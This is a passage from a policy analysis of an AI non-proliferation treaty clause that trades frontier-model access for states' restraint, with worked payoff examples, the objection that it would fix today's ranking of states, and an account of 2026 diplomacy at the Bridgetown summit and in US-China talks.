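MIRI's treaty drafts rely mainly on exclusion. Denying chips to outsiders lowers A₀, which in the test has the same effect as raising the value of the promised access by the same amount.

For the middle power, exclusion could work better than any realistic improvement in access. If exclusion reduced the value of its outside option from $17 billion to $12 billion, the result would rise from −1.1 to +2.9. Exclusion is also useful against a state that joins for the benefits and then cheats, because the state would return to a worse position outside the treaty.

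Exclusion would be less effective if the state could still get open-weight models or buy from another supplier. If the value of its outside option fell only to $15 billion, the result would be +0.5. The state might also value its own programme more once it had lost access to foreign models. If that value (F) rose from $4 billion to $6 billion, the result would become −1.5 and the exclusion would fail.

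There is some evidence of this reaction. Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could buy from Nvidia under licence, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. China would probably have wanted domestic chips anyway, so this doesn't prove that the restrictions caused the shift. France's government, which is much friendlier than China's, responded in June to a much shorter interruption.

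Excluding non-members can persuade a country to join and still leave it worse off than before the treaty. In the first example, the middle power began with $21 billion a year, $17 billion from access and $4 billion from its own programme. Once the access available outside the treaty fell to $12 billion, staying out would leave it with $16 billion, while joining would give it an expected $18.9 billion. It would therefore sign, despite being $2.1 billion a year worse off than before. The test only compares joining with staying out under the new conditions, and a government could reasonably see such an offer as coercion.

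Countries that buy AI can also threaten to exclude sellers from their markets. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted every purchase of AI to include the buyer's right to shut it off. A small country can't impose such terms alone, because AI companies can do without that country's business. A large group of buyers might succeed, and could also ask for a more reliable supply.

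Some people who want China to slow down would use incentives other than model access. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* suggests technical briefings, concessions in other areas of policy and looser limits on chip exports, along with threats and, as a last resort, sabotage. It would be better to offer a rival concessions on trade or security than chips, which it could use to train forbidden models.

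### The hierarchy objection

Critics could accept all the calculations and still reject the clause because it would make today's ranking of states permanent. A few countries would build the most powerful systems, test them and decide when to share them. The rest would promise to keep relying on those countries for access. A poor country with no programme gives up nothing when it signs, but thirty years later it might have the money and researchers to build its own models and still be bound by its promise not to.

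Several governments have raised related objections, though not to a specific access clause. Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*, she warned that inequality would grow if the capacity to develop and govern AI stayed in a few rich regions. Outlook India reported that India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, warned against new divides and wanted developing countries to share tools they had built themselves.

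The objection is practical as well as moral. Countries that use only foreign models may lose the researchers who could tell them whether a supplier's safety claims are true. They may also have to accept another country's judgement about what a model should refuse to discuss. These losses belong in F, but a government can easily overlook them when it has no frontier programme whose budget it could measure.

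Supporters can reply that the hierarchy already exists. Barbados would not gain a frontier laboratory by refusing to sign, and it might lose reserved capacity it could use. If additional frontier programmes are seriously dangerous, equal freedom to build them would also be a poor form of equality, since a catastrophe could harm countries that had no part in causing it. This reply is strong if the agreement limits every state, but weaker if it limits only the states receiving access.

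Expiry dates would help persuade states to accept. A state could promise restraint for five years at a time, with its training limit ending automatically unless it chose to renew. It would then keep some bargaining power as it became richer, and the supplier would have to keep making a worthwhile offer. The supplier would have less certainty, and several states might leave in the same year. Staggering the renewal dates would reduce that risk.

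The clause could also let a state that met strict security and safety standards join a common frontier project, or train models above the limit with the approval of an international body. Few states would use this right soon, but it would answer part of the objection, because a state's right to build would depend on what it could do safely rather than on how early it had started.

### What governments offered in November 2026

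The two most relevant diplomatic efforts that month produced no reported offer of frontier access in return for restraint. The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted on 23 November, called for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. Berliner Zeitung described the call as a political appeal with no firm financial commitments and found no evidence of commitments by Washington or Beijing.

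Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. States could still use it to negotiate access, since participants at the summit discussed safety and inclusion together, but a voluntary framework would give little protection to a state that agreed not to build its own models.

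ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September to exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. "Benefits" could in principle include access to each other's models, but experts told VOA they didn't expect the two sides to discuss technological cooperation, and President Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead.

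Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought a grand bargain or AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The leaders agreed that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported that Trump, in his speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, rejected any global regulation that would control or restrain AI.

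After the trip, Bessent said that remote access to advanced chips "has been curtailed". The United States was therefore reducing China's access to AI, but no public account of the talks includes a US request that China give up building frontier models.
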